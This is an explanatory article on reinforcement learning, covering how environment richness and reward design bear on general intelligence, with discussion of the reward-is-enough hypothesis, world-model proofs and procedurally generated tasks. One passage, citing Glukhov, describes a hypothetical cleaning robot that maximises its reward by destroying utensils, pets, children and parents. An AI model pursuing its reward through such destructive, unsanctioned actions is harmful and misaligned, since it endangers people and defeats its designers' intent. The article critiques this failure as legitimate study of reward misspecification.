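# Environment Richness and Reward Design in Producing General Intelligence

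## What an environment and a reward are in machine learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on its environment, which is everything outside it. After each action it receives an observation and a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, whereas in supervised learning a program learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Engineers have used RL to build programs that play Go and chess, to make robot arms grip objects and, more recently, to improve the answers and code that chatbots write.

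Some researchers think an agent that learns by this method in a demanding enough environment might acquire general intelligence. Whether it would then do what its designers intended is a separate question that depends heavily on the reward.

### An agent in a kitchen

*Reward is enough*, a paper by four researchers at the AI company DeepMind (Silver, Singh et al., 2021), describes a kitchen robot whose only goal is cleanliness. Its cameras deliver an image of the worktop, a control program picks a movement, and the arm carries a plate to the sink. The robot then receives a new image and a number that measures how clean the kitchen is. The cycle repeats for as long as the robot runs. The paper suggests in a footnote that the number might come from a person who inspects the kitchen now and then.

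The agent is only the robot's decision-making program. The arm, motors and cameras belong to the environment, along with the plates, the family and the inspector, because anything the program cannot change at will lies outside the agent. The program has to work around a stiff wrist joint just as it has to work around a stuck drawer. The reward also lies outside the agent, because it defines the task, and an agent that could set its own score would have no task left.

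In symbols, let $O_t$ be the observation at time step $t$ and $A_t$ the action. The history $H_t$ is everything that has passed between the two sides so far: $O_1, A_1, \dots, O_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t$. The agent is then a rule $\alpha$ and the environment a rule $\varepsilon$:

$$A_t = \alpha(H_t)$$

$$O_{t+1} = \varepsilon(H_t, A_t, \eta_t)$$

The term $\eta_t$ stands for chance, such as whether the same grip on the same wet glass holds or slips. The rule $\alpha$ uses the whole history because the latest image may leave out something important, such as the greasy pan the robot put in the oven an hour ago. The reward $R_t$ arrives with each observation. The two equations don't specify how either rule works inside, so $\varepsilon$ can be the physics of a real kitchen, the code of a video game or a person typing replies.

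### Adding up the reward

The agent's objective is a total over time, usually one that counts later rewards for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot can spend its next three steps wiping the worktop, for rewards of 1, 1 and 1, or loading and running the dishwasher, for rewards of 0, 0 and 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 for wiping and 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 for the dishwasher. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the totals are 1.75 and 1, so wiping becomes the better plan.

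Even a discount factor close to 1 makes an agent give little weight to distant rewards. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, calculate that at $\gamma = 0.95$ a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 ten steps ahead and about 0.004 a hundred steps ahead. Such an agent does not plan much beyond $1/(1-\gamma) = 20$ steps. They also compare an agent that earns 0.9 at every step with one that experiments for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 at every step. The first has earned 90 after 100 steps and 900 after 1,000, while the second has earned 36 and 936. Which agent is better depends on the time horizon, which someone has to choose before training starts.

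An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Most papers write it as $\pi$ and let it assign a probability to each possible action. The value function gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each situation onward if it follows its policy. Reward and value can differ. For example, an agent cleaning a kitchen gets little reward while the dishwasher is half loaded and plates cover the worktop, but the value of that situation is high because the kitchen is only a few steps from being clean. Many RL algorithms estimate values and then choose the action that leads to the highest one.

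An agent can estimate rewards only from what it has tried. If the robot finds early on that wiping earns reward, training strengthens the habit of wiping, and the robot may never open the dishwasher. It has to explore, which means taking actions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict and giving up some reward to do so. The crudest method is to act at random now and then. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, point out that random search becomes wasteful as the number of possibilities grows, especially where reward is sparse. A robot rewarded only when the whole kitchen is spotless would have to stumble on a long sequence of correct movements before it received any reward.

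### Episodes and streams

When AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, plays Go, each game is an episode. The program receives a reward of 0 at every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and the next game starts from an empty board. Episodes suit training well because the reset undoes the damage from a mistake, so the agent can make the same one a million times.

The kitchen robot in a family home has no reset. A plate it breaks on Monday is still broken on Tuesday, the children grow, and somebody replaces the cooker. It faces one continuing stream of experience, as animals do. Silver and colleagues emphasize this case. In such a stream, problems overlap and recur rather than arriving as separate, labelled tasks, and they depend partly on what the agent did before. If the stream is endless, a plain sum of rewards can grow without limit. Discounting with a factor $\gamma$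 below 1 keeps the sum finite when rewards are bounded. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of exactly 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

### Where language models fit

Language models enter the loop late in their training. A developer first pretrains a neural network on a very large body of text, from which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a base model asked for the capital of Italy may produce another quiz question, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text. Developers then train the model on examples of good replies, and often on people's choices between pairs of answers, before they turn to RL. For the RL stage, *DéjàQ* (2026) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state,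 and the environment responds by adding the token to the text. When the model completes a mathematical answer, a program called a verifier compares it with the known solution and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training maximises this reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference version of the model.

When no program can check a task, developers can have a second language model score the answer against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. The score may also come from a reward model, a network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this network as the environment in which the language model trains. All of this training starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, so a language model's abilities are poor evidence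 of what reward can produce from nothing.

### What makes an environment rich

An environment is rich if an agent can earn high reward in it only by using many different abilities. Silver and colleagues tabulate the dimensions along which environments vary to show how broad the notion of an environment is. They do not rank environments by these dimensions, but several of them affect how demanding a task is.

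| Dimension | Usually less demanding | Usually more demanding | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | The agent observes everything relevant | It observes only a part | A dirty pan sits behind a cupboard door |
| Other agents | None | Several | Children make a new mess, or help if asked |
| Stationarity | The rules stay the same | The rules change | The family buys a different dishwasher |
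| Termination | Episodes with resets | A continuing stream | A broken plate stays broken |
| Reality | A simulation | The physical world, perhaps with people in it | Grease and glare differ from any programmer's model of them |

An agent needs memory when a pan is hidden, and some ability to predict and influence people when children are present. The last row is the least reliable guide to how much an environment requires of an agent. A real conveyor belt that carries identical boxes past a robot arm requires very little, while a simulated world full of competing agents can require a lot.

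An environment's richness depends on its reward as well as on how detailed its world is. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complex environment, with intricate relations between actions and observations, in which the reward is always at its maximum whatever the agent does. Every policy is optimal there, including doing nothing. A photorealistic kitchen would be just as poor an environment if a robot earned the maximum reward for standing still. Legg and Hutter consider a problem hard when its simplest good solution is complex. In Go, the visible world is only a grid with black and white stones, but AlphaZero had to learn openings, local fights and the balance between territory and influence to win.

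How much an agent can learn from an environment also depends on the agent's current abilities. Jiang and colleagues observe that an agent learns nothing more from a fixed challenge it can already meet, and gains little useful experience from one far beyond its abilities. They call a simulator static if its range of variation stays the same throughout training. Even NetHack, a dungeon game whose layout can differ between episodes, is static by this definition, because its designers fixed in advance what can vary.

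### Two definitions of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turn it into a formula for the intelligence $\Upsilon$ of an agent $\pi$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

The sum runs over $E$, the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. This cap replaces discounting, so the definition doesn't need a value for $\gamma$. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 5-bit description would have a weight of 1/32, and one with a 15-bit description would have a weight of 1/32,768.

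The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. People who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Their measure gives higher scores to agents that make the same kind of guess as people do. It also ranks some familiar machines sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores below a simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought reward after each observation, because Deep Blue does superbly in one environment of small weight and badly in almost all others.

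No one can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes a practical test hard to build. The measure also faces conceptual objections. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting those environments. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, doubts that any single number can capture intelligence and treats skill at achieving goals as one of its several aspects.

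Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing agents with each other on a stated set of tasks. Agent A is more general than agent B if it reaches a threshold of acceptable performance on more of the tasks, and also does at least as well as B on the tasks where B reaches the threshold. Suppose one robot can wash dishes and mop floors, and another can mop floors, sort rubbish and polish cutlery but breaks every dish. The second robot passes more tasks, but neither is more general, because the second does worse on dishes. The definition therefore leaves some pairs of agents unranked. Jiang and colleagues are most interested in a system that keeps becoming more general over time, which they call an "increasingly general intelligence". By default, they measure its generality against the tasks that people do or would benefit from.

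Researchers can use only the relative definition in experiments, and their results hold only for the tasks they chose. A robot that is more general than another across twenty kitchen chores may be no better outside the kitchen.

### Two hypotheses about reward

The RL researcher Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis, which holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be treated as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates it as the claim that any goal a designer might conceive is one that a learning agent could pursue by maximising some reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) remarks that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for it to hold.

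Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which holds that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in its environment. In their view, pursuing almost any reward would produce these abilities if the environment is complex enough, without a designer having to reward each one separately, for instance whenever the agent names an object correctly. They also conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in such environments will in practice develop this intelligence, but they give no guarantee of how much experience that would take.

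Either hypothesis could be true and the other false. A number might be able to express every human goal, even if training an agent to maximise that number doesn't make it intelligent. Or almost any reward in a complex world might produce a capable agent, even if some of the things people want cannot be written as a reward. Silver and colleagues expect that a kitchen robot would need much the same perception and dexterity whether it maximised cleanliness or positive feedback from its user. The two robots might be equally capable, but only the one trained for cleanliness would be rewarded for cleaning behind the cooker, where the user never looks.

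## Why general intelligence may need a rich environment

The reward-is-enough hypothesis rests on a claim about the world more than on any learning algorithm. Silver and colleagues argue that natural environments are too complicated for an animal or a machine to do well in them with a few tricks. Their argument has three steps:

1. In a complex world, an agent can obtain high reward only by using many abilities, such as perception, memory, planning and dealing with others.
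2. An agent that does obtain high reward in such a world therefore has those abilities.
3. A powerful enough learning algorithm, placed in such a world, will in practice find behaviour that obtains high reward.

If all three hold, engineers could get general intelligence from a demanding world, a simple reward and a strong learner.

### The pebble collector

To show how simple the reward can be, Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. At first it only needs to recognise pebbles and pick them up. To collect many more, it would have to find pebble beaches, learn how waves and tides move the stones, and store what it gathers. To collect even more, it might persuade people to help, quarry rock to make new pebbles, or build a corporation. The agent would learn about tides because they move pebbles, even though it receives no reward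 for understanding them.

The step from needing an ability to having it is close to a definition. If no behaviour without memory earns high reward, an agent that earns high reward must be using memory. Whether the world really requires many abilities is a factual question, and the answer depends on how much reward counts as high. An agent that walks up and down one beach collects pebbles every day with little more than eyesight and a gripper, and it needs the corporation only near the top of the range. (Rich environments meet this condition by definition, so the open question is which worlds are rich.)

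The claim about learning is a conjecture, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. A training algorithm might settle on walking the beach and never discover quarrying, because an agent collects fewer pebbles while taking the first steps towards a quarry.

Silver and colleagues' main evidence that learning can succeed is AlphaZero. Go researchers had earlier split the game into openings, shape, tactics and endgames and pursued each with its own objective, such as memorising sequences or recognising patterns, but they found it very hard to combine the parts. AlphaZero was rewarded only for winning, but it combined all of these skills and played new opening sequences. Trained on chess, the same algorithm learned different skills, such as keeping its pieces mobile and its king safe. A robot arm rewarded for successful grips learned to separate objects and adjust its grasp. Silver and colleagues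 concede that these environments are far narrower than an animal's.

"Reward is enough" gives no guarantee of how fast an agent would learn, and it accepts that someone could construct artificial environments in which learning fails. It also does not say which environment would produce the most intelligent behaviour. Friends, foes, teachers, toys and libraries all shape what an agent becomes able to do, but the paper predicts that some form of intelligence will emerge regardless, just as children develop sophisticated abilities in any culture. The comparison with children is weak support, because evolution had shaped a child's brain before the child had any experience.

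Even if the whole argument is correct, most of the work of building a generally intelligent agent remains. In *What's Next if Reward is Enough?*, Rajagopal (2023) asks which learning algorithm the agent should use, what its reward function should look like and how it could generalise quickly to new tasks, and looks to research on animal learning for answers.

### How little the choice of reward matters

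Silver and colleagues infer from the pebble example that intelligence is robust to the choice of reward. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or number of offspring instead of its satiety would still have to climb, handle nuts and remember where it buried them. They suggest that the ability to generate intelligence may often be "orthogonal" to the goal, or independent of it.

This can't be true of every reward. An agent learns nothing from the constant reward in Legg and Hutter's example, and it learns little from a reward it can maximize early on. Silver and colleagues mention battery life as a goal that might require a wide range of abilities. That is plausible for a robot that has to find its own power in a forest, but in a kitchen with a charging dock, the robot's best policy is to stay on the dock. So intelligence is robust, at most, across rewards that stay hard to increase in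 the agent's environment.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the claim that a robot rewarded for cleanliness must become a skilled household helper. The robot could also earn its reward by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. A designer has to add constraints to prevent this, and may need to add more when the household gains a toddler or a pet parakeet. Glukhov concludes that much of the intelligence comes from the designer.

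This example only partly undermines the claim about abilities. A robot would need formidable abilities to empty a house against the family's wishes. But keeping the empty house clean takes almost none, so the robot would have raised its reward by making its environment poorer, and it would no longer be under any pressure to learn language or social skills. The example is more troubling for the designers, because the robot may be as capable as the one they wanted and still empty the house to increase a reward that sounded harmless.

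### Whether reward explains anything

Roitblat makes a more basic complaint in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), arguing that Silver and colleagues' reasoning is circular. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure that success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximisation of reward. Roitblat compares this to the student in Molière's play who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue.

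The charge of circularity is fair against the second step of the argument, which adds almost nothing to the first. It doesn't apply to the conjecture about learning, which could fail in a way that a circular claim could not. Someone could train an agent in a demanding world with a simple reward and find that it never acquired memory or planning.

Roitblat also disputes AlphaZero as evidence. Its programmers gave it the rules, a representation of the board, a list of possible moves and a way to search ahead through them, and they had it play against itself. It didn't have to discover that it was playing a game or that players take turns. In his TechTalks essay, Roitblat finds no evidence that it could learn Monopoly. He argues that reward can select among the alternatives available to an agent but cannot create them. In his example, a mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate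 by sonar, even though those abilities would be useful there.

Glukhov illustrates the same limit with methods for sending data over a noisy channel. The simplest is to send each signal several times. Each repetition makes an error less likely but adds to the data sent, so an optimiser can look for the best number of repetitions. A block code instead attaches a short summary to each block of data, which the receiver can use to repair errors with much less extra data. Adjusting the number of repetitions never leads to a block code. Glukhov calls that adjustment an optimisation and the block code an invention, and holds that an agent trained to maximise a single reward could not produce inventions.

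That last conclusion goes too far, because whether it holds depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can choose only the number of repetitions will never find a block code, but one that can write programs might. AlphaZero's programmers supplied every move it could make, yet it combined those moves into strategies they had not supplied.

The practical difficulty is exploration. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, recall that anyone who waits for a pigeon to start bowling before giving it the first reward will wait a very long time. If an agent has ten possible actions and chooses at random a tenth of the time, it takes any particular action it doesn't currently favour with a probability of 1 in 100. The chance that it takes five such actions in the right order is 1 in 10 billion. Cleverer exploration helps,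 but Johanson and colleagues think there are limits to how much it can help in a large world without prior knowledge. They ask instead whether natural environments have some feature that leads animals towards new behaviour, and whether the environments researchers train agents in lack it.

### Evidence from animals and simulated traders

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis holds that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with the complexity of its environment. This makes complexity part of the explanation of why minds evolved, but it does not imply that a complex environment will always produce one. Plants, for example, grow in the same forests as squirrels but have no brains. They are also the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, as Glukhov points out, with bacteria a distant second. If reproduction is the reward, then most living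 matter on Earth obtains it without a brain, even though the environment is very rich.

Johanson and colleagues cite two bodies of evidence that surroundings matter for animals with brains. In one, researchers rear laboratory rodents in larger cages with more companions, changing toys and feeding places, and a running wheel. These animals learn and remember better, their nerve cells form more branched connections, and their brains weigh more. The experiments are informative because researchers control the cage. But ordinary laboratory cages are so bare that enrichment may partly make up for deprivation, and because the rodents get toys, exercise and company together, it is unclear which of them helped. The improvements are also still far from general intelligence.

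A second piece of evidence is that primate species that typically live in larger groups have larger brains, after adjusting for body size. The pattern holds across species whose brain sizes span three orders of magnitude. According to the social brain hypothesis, early primates formed larger groups for reasons such as protection from predators, and group life then created problems that favoured greater intelligence. But the correlation would look the same if larger brains had made larger groups possible. It also concerns evolution over millions of years, so it may be weak evidence about what one agent learns during its own training.

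Other researchers consider climate the main factor. *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2020) reviews theories of human evolution in East Africa. Older theories emphasise a specific change, such as the spread of savannah, while later ones emphasise the general complexity of the environment, which Nisioti and Moulin-Frier attribute mainly to a variable climate. Natural selection may favour fixed, inborn behaviour in a constant environment, and favours learning when conditions change noticeably between generations but slowly enough within a lifetime for experience to remain useful. The evidence on tool use is also mixed, since tool use is associated with environmental factors such as the risk that resources fail in societies that gather food, but with group size in those that produce it.

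Johanson and colleagues built a simulated world called Fruit Market to study economic incentives as one possible ingredient. Its agents differ in what they can produce and what they like to eat, and they start without knowing how to trade or even that other agents have goals. Through RL, they learned to produce, exchange and consume fruit. When the experimenters changed supply or demand, prices shifted largely as introductory economics predicts. Where prices differed between regions, some agents bought fruit where it was cheap and carried it to where it was expensive. These agents profited from price differences that other agents had created, without any specific reward for acting as merchants.

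This is a small example of what Silver and colleagues describe, but Johanson and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion from such work. They found that the rewards, the bartering actions available, the design of the agents and the ability to eat the traded goods could all help or hinder the emergence of trade. They also propose a thought experiment in which a hundred advanced agents live together in a 3D world with realistic physics and talk through a language model. They doubt that this complexity alone would produce continuing innovation, and think the agents would also need incentives to innovate. If they are right, the specifics of the environment matter much more than Silver and colleagues allow, and engineers cannot put off deciding which environment to use.

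### What a general agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a sufficiently broad set of goals must have learned a world model, meaning a set of predictions about what follows from each action. This holds even if its designers gave it no separate component for making predictions.

The proof applies to a simple kind of environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always observes the current state. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Taking a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state with a probability $p$ that never changes. The agent also receives a goal, and it always acts the same way given the same history and goal. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as loading the dishwasher, running it and emptying it, or a choice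 between several sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

Richens and colleagues then assume that the agent is competent. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best probability that any agent could achieve. With $\delta = 0.1$, for instance, it must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal where the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time. From the choices of such an agent, an observer can estimate the probability $p$ of any such transition with an error of at most

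$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

The observer gets this estimate by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a dishwasher cycle leaves a load clean. The agent's goal is either to press a red button and then see at most 13 clean loads in the next 20 cycles, or to press a green button and then see more than 13. An optimal agent presses the button for whichever outcome is more likely. The observer repeats the bet with 14 in place of 13, then 15, and so on. If the agent presses green at 13 and switches to red at 14, the observer can estimate the probability of a clean load as 14/20, or 0.7. The agent could not choose well across all these bets unless its policy somehow reflected that probability.

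The bound tightens as goals get longer. For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the maximum error is about 0.075 at depth 101 and about 0.0075 at depth 10,001. A much less reliable agent, with $\delta = 0.9$, must handle goals of depth 901 to give the same bound of 0.075. The bound is less informative for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the bound for the better agent at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about that transition. An agent that optimizes only for the next outcome needs no world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the transition probabilities from its choices.

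They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The environment is tiny, but the experiment suggests that the link between competence and knowledge doesn't require an agent to be reliable on every goal.

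*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, that the agent acts deterministically and that it observes the full state. The result still holds for $\delta$ below one half, with a looser bound. For agents that don't act at random, goals that offer a choice between only two sequences are enough. Cifuentes admits that the extension to hidden states is odd. In an environment where every state looks alike, the best policy in the proof is to make one informed choice and then move at random, and the agent can achieve its goal without noticing. The extension works because the goals refer to the true states and the agent has unlimited time. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for slowness.

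Richens and colleagues prove that a general agent must have a world model. The reward-is-enough argument needs a different result, that a rich world will produce a general agent, and their theorem does not cover training. It can rule out a general agent that knows nothing about how its environment works, but only training experiments can show whether a given environment produces a general agent. The theorem also concerns many goals in one environment, whereas the pebble collector has a single goal. Applying it to the pebble collector would first require showing that collecting pebbles forces the agent to become good at many different sub-goals, which is the factual claim that Silver and colleagues make about complex worlds. Adapting to changed environments takes even more knowledge. An agent can achieve any goal in one environment without knowing which of two things that change together causes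 the other, but it needs that knowledge to cope when something alters the relation between them.

Richens and colleagues suggest that their result might make some of the biological theories unnecessary. The goals in the proof are simple either-or tasks for a single agent. An animal that had to get such tasks right the first time, perhaps because failure meant death, would need a world model even if it faced no social rivalry or uncertain food supply. This would explain why a model is useful to the animal, but not how the animal came to have one or whether such tasks were common enough in nature to matter.

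### Breadth from human text

Language models are the most awkward case for the view that broad ability has to come from acting in a rich world. They learned to write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents mainly by predicting text that people had written. This is consistent with the hypothesis that reward in a complex environment is enough for intelligence, since the hypothesis allows for other routes. But their success removes much of the practical reason to start with an agent that knows nothing.

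Silver and Sutton accept much of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). RL agents had by then mastered Go, poker, StarCraft II and manipulating a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, all problems with precisely defined rewards. But Silver and Sutton acknowledge that those agents did not progress from closed problems in simulation to open-ended problems in the real world. Agents trained on human data became competent at a much wider range of tasks, and many researchers moved away from RL.

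Text can replace a rich environment to this extent because the people who wrote it lived in one. They tried things and wrote down much of what they learned, so a model can learn the results without repeating the attempts. Pretraining also eases the problem of the bowling pigeon. A model that has read many proofs or computer programs sometimes produces rough versions of good ones, which RL can then strengthen, whereas an untrained network would almost never produce even a rough version by chance.

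Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that imitation has limits. For example, a large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to contain all the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester. Silver and Sutton extend this argument, claiming that an agent trained only to copy people can become competent at much of what people do but is unlikely to surpass them across many important subjects. They add that strong models have used up, or soon will use up, most of the high-quality text that could improve them, and that progress from human data alone is slowing. New theorems and scientific discoveries are by definition not in the existing data. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by invoking spirits, and it would have had to test its beliefs against the world to do better. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to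 learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards measured from the consequences of their actions.

This argument combines two limits. One is a shortage of data, which more text would relieve if people could write it fast enough. The other is a limit on what copying can achieve, however much text is available. This second limit is harder to establish because a model can combine facts and methods that no single author put together, and some of those combinations may be new.

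Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs in a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs created by people and generated about a hundred million more by interacting with the checking system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and did better than systems that relied more on human data. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that its language model developed advanced problem-solving strategies when researchers rewarded it for solving problems without explicitly teaching it how.

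Both results are good evidence that acting and receiving reward can add a great deal to imitation, but weaker evidence that imitation has a ceiling. Nobody could compare AlphaProof with a system trained on a hundred million human proofs, because people have not written that many. A shortage of data would therefore explain its success as well as a limit on imitation would. Mathematics is also unusually favourable to RL, since a checker can score any number of attempts with little computation and no errors.

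The same difficulty applies to the language models trained with RL in 2025 and 2026. These models learn from text first, so their achievements are evidence about the two methods together. A proof of a previously unsolved problem is stronger evidence than a contest medal, because the model cannot have copied that proof from its training text. To measure how much RL contributed, researchers would have to test the model as it was before RL on the same problems, with the same number of attempts.

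## Generating varied tasks, and what variety does for generalisation

An agent that earns a high score in training may have learned how a kind of world works or just memorised one example of it. To find out which, researchers train an agent on some levels of a game and test it on others. This takes thousands of levels, so researchers write programs to generate the levels, a technique called procedural generation.

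### New levels of the same game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) used a simple platform game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the right end. The coin is the only reward, and touching an obstacle ends the attempt. (Because the coin is always at the right end, other researchers later used the game to study which goal an agent learns.) A program generates each level from a single number, so the number of levels is practically unlimited.

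Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. They then tested every agent on new levels without further training. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents solved, for a three-layer neural network and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
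|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

After practising on 100 levels, both networks were almost perfect on those levels but failed on a third of new ones. The deeper network needed about 4,000 practice levels before the gap between its success rates on practice and new levels shrank to two percentage points.

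Mazes took far more training levels. An agent trained on 16,000 random mazes solved 99% of them but only 87% of new ones, and the gap closed completely only at about 128,000 training mazes. The agent saw only the nearby cells and had to remember where it had been, which Cobbe and colleagues think makes generalising harder. The number of levels needed therefore depends on the game and on the network.

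*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels of a game to close the generalisation gap. In another test, agents always played the same levels in the same order and returned to the first after a failure, roughly as in the Atari games long used as benchmarks. They became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

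Variety can also improve performance during training. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, the average training score was 10.4 with 1,600 levels and 16.0 with an unlimited supply, even though a larger set is harder to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set acts as a curriculum, because skills learned on easy levels carry over to hard ones.

In all these experiments, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues also trained a separate agent for each Procgen game. An agent that plays new levels as well as its training levels has therefore learned only one game, and may still play the other fifteen badly.

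### New games in the same world

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind set out to train an agent that could play games it had never encountered. They built XLand, a simulated 3D world in which the landscape, the other players and the rules of the game all vary. Each goal combines simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see an opponent". The agent receives a description of its goal and earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the goal holds. A game lasts two minutes, or 900 steps. In hide-and-seek, each player's goal uses one relation. The seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's is not to be seen by the opponent.

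A few ingredients can generate an enormous number of tasks. A 9-by-9 grid of tiles allows more than $10^{16}$ usable landscapes. About 200 basic relations allow more than $10^{37}$ two-player games when goals have three alternatives, each made of three relations.

Most of these tasks are useless to a given agent at a given moment. Stooke and colleagues therefore ran the agent ten times on each proposed task, along with a control policy that acted at random, and kept the task only if it passed three tests:

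- The agent rarely gets a high score, so the task is not too easy.
- The agent nearly always does better than the random policy, so the task is not too hard.
- The random policy does badly, so reward does not come without effort.

One possible setting would reject a task if the agent scored above 450 in any of the ten runs, if it failed to beat the random policy by more than 2 points in every run, or if the random policy averaged 5 or more. Training also adjusted these thresholds as the agents improved. When Stooke and colleagues removed the selection and kept everything else, the score at the tenth percentile of tasks, which measures performance on an agent's weaker tasks, fell by about 65%.

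Training ran through five generations of agents, each of which began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. The final generation earned some reward on 95% of the held-out test tasks, and the rest turned out to be impossible for people too. This is a low bar, since reward on one step out of 900 is enough. A set of 42 hand-written tasks is more informative. The agent averaged 585 points on these, which is at least 65% of what a perfect player could get. They included versions of capture the flag and hide-and-seek, neither of which appeared in training.

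One of the handmade tasks put the target on a raised floor with no ramp, a situation the training generator could not produce. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may have been a search for a ramp or just a habit of moving objects around when nothing else works. The agent did less well in a variant of rock-paper-scissors played with coloured spheres. It learned to take the opponent's sphere, but never deliberately picked the colour that would have beaten that sphere.

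### Learning a new task within minutes

Some tasks can't be solved at first sight because their rules are hidden. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added such rules to XLand. For example, one rule might make a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they come near each other, and a purple cube appear. The agent, AdA, may not know which objects react or what they produce, so it has to experiment.

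AdA gets several trials at each task. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory and its neural network does not change. Any improvement from one trial to the next therefore comes from what the agent remembers. In one task, where combining the wrong objects led to a dead end, AdA tried combinations in its first trials, then repeated the one that worked and did so faster.

With up to 13 trials, AdA improved on more than 80% of new tasks from the training distribution. On 30 handmade tasks, its median score rose with practice about as steeply as human players' scores did, or more steeply. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. The comparison also covers only time spent on the new task, and AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps, equivalent to more than a century of play at normal speed.

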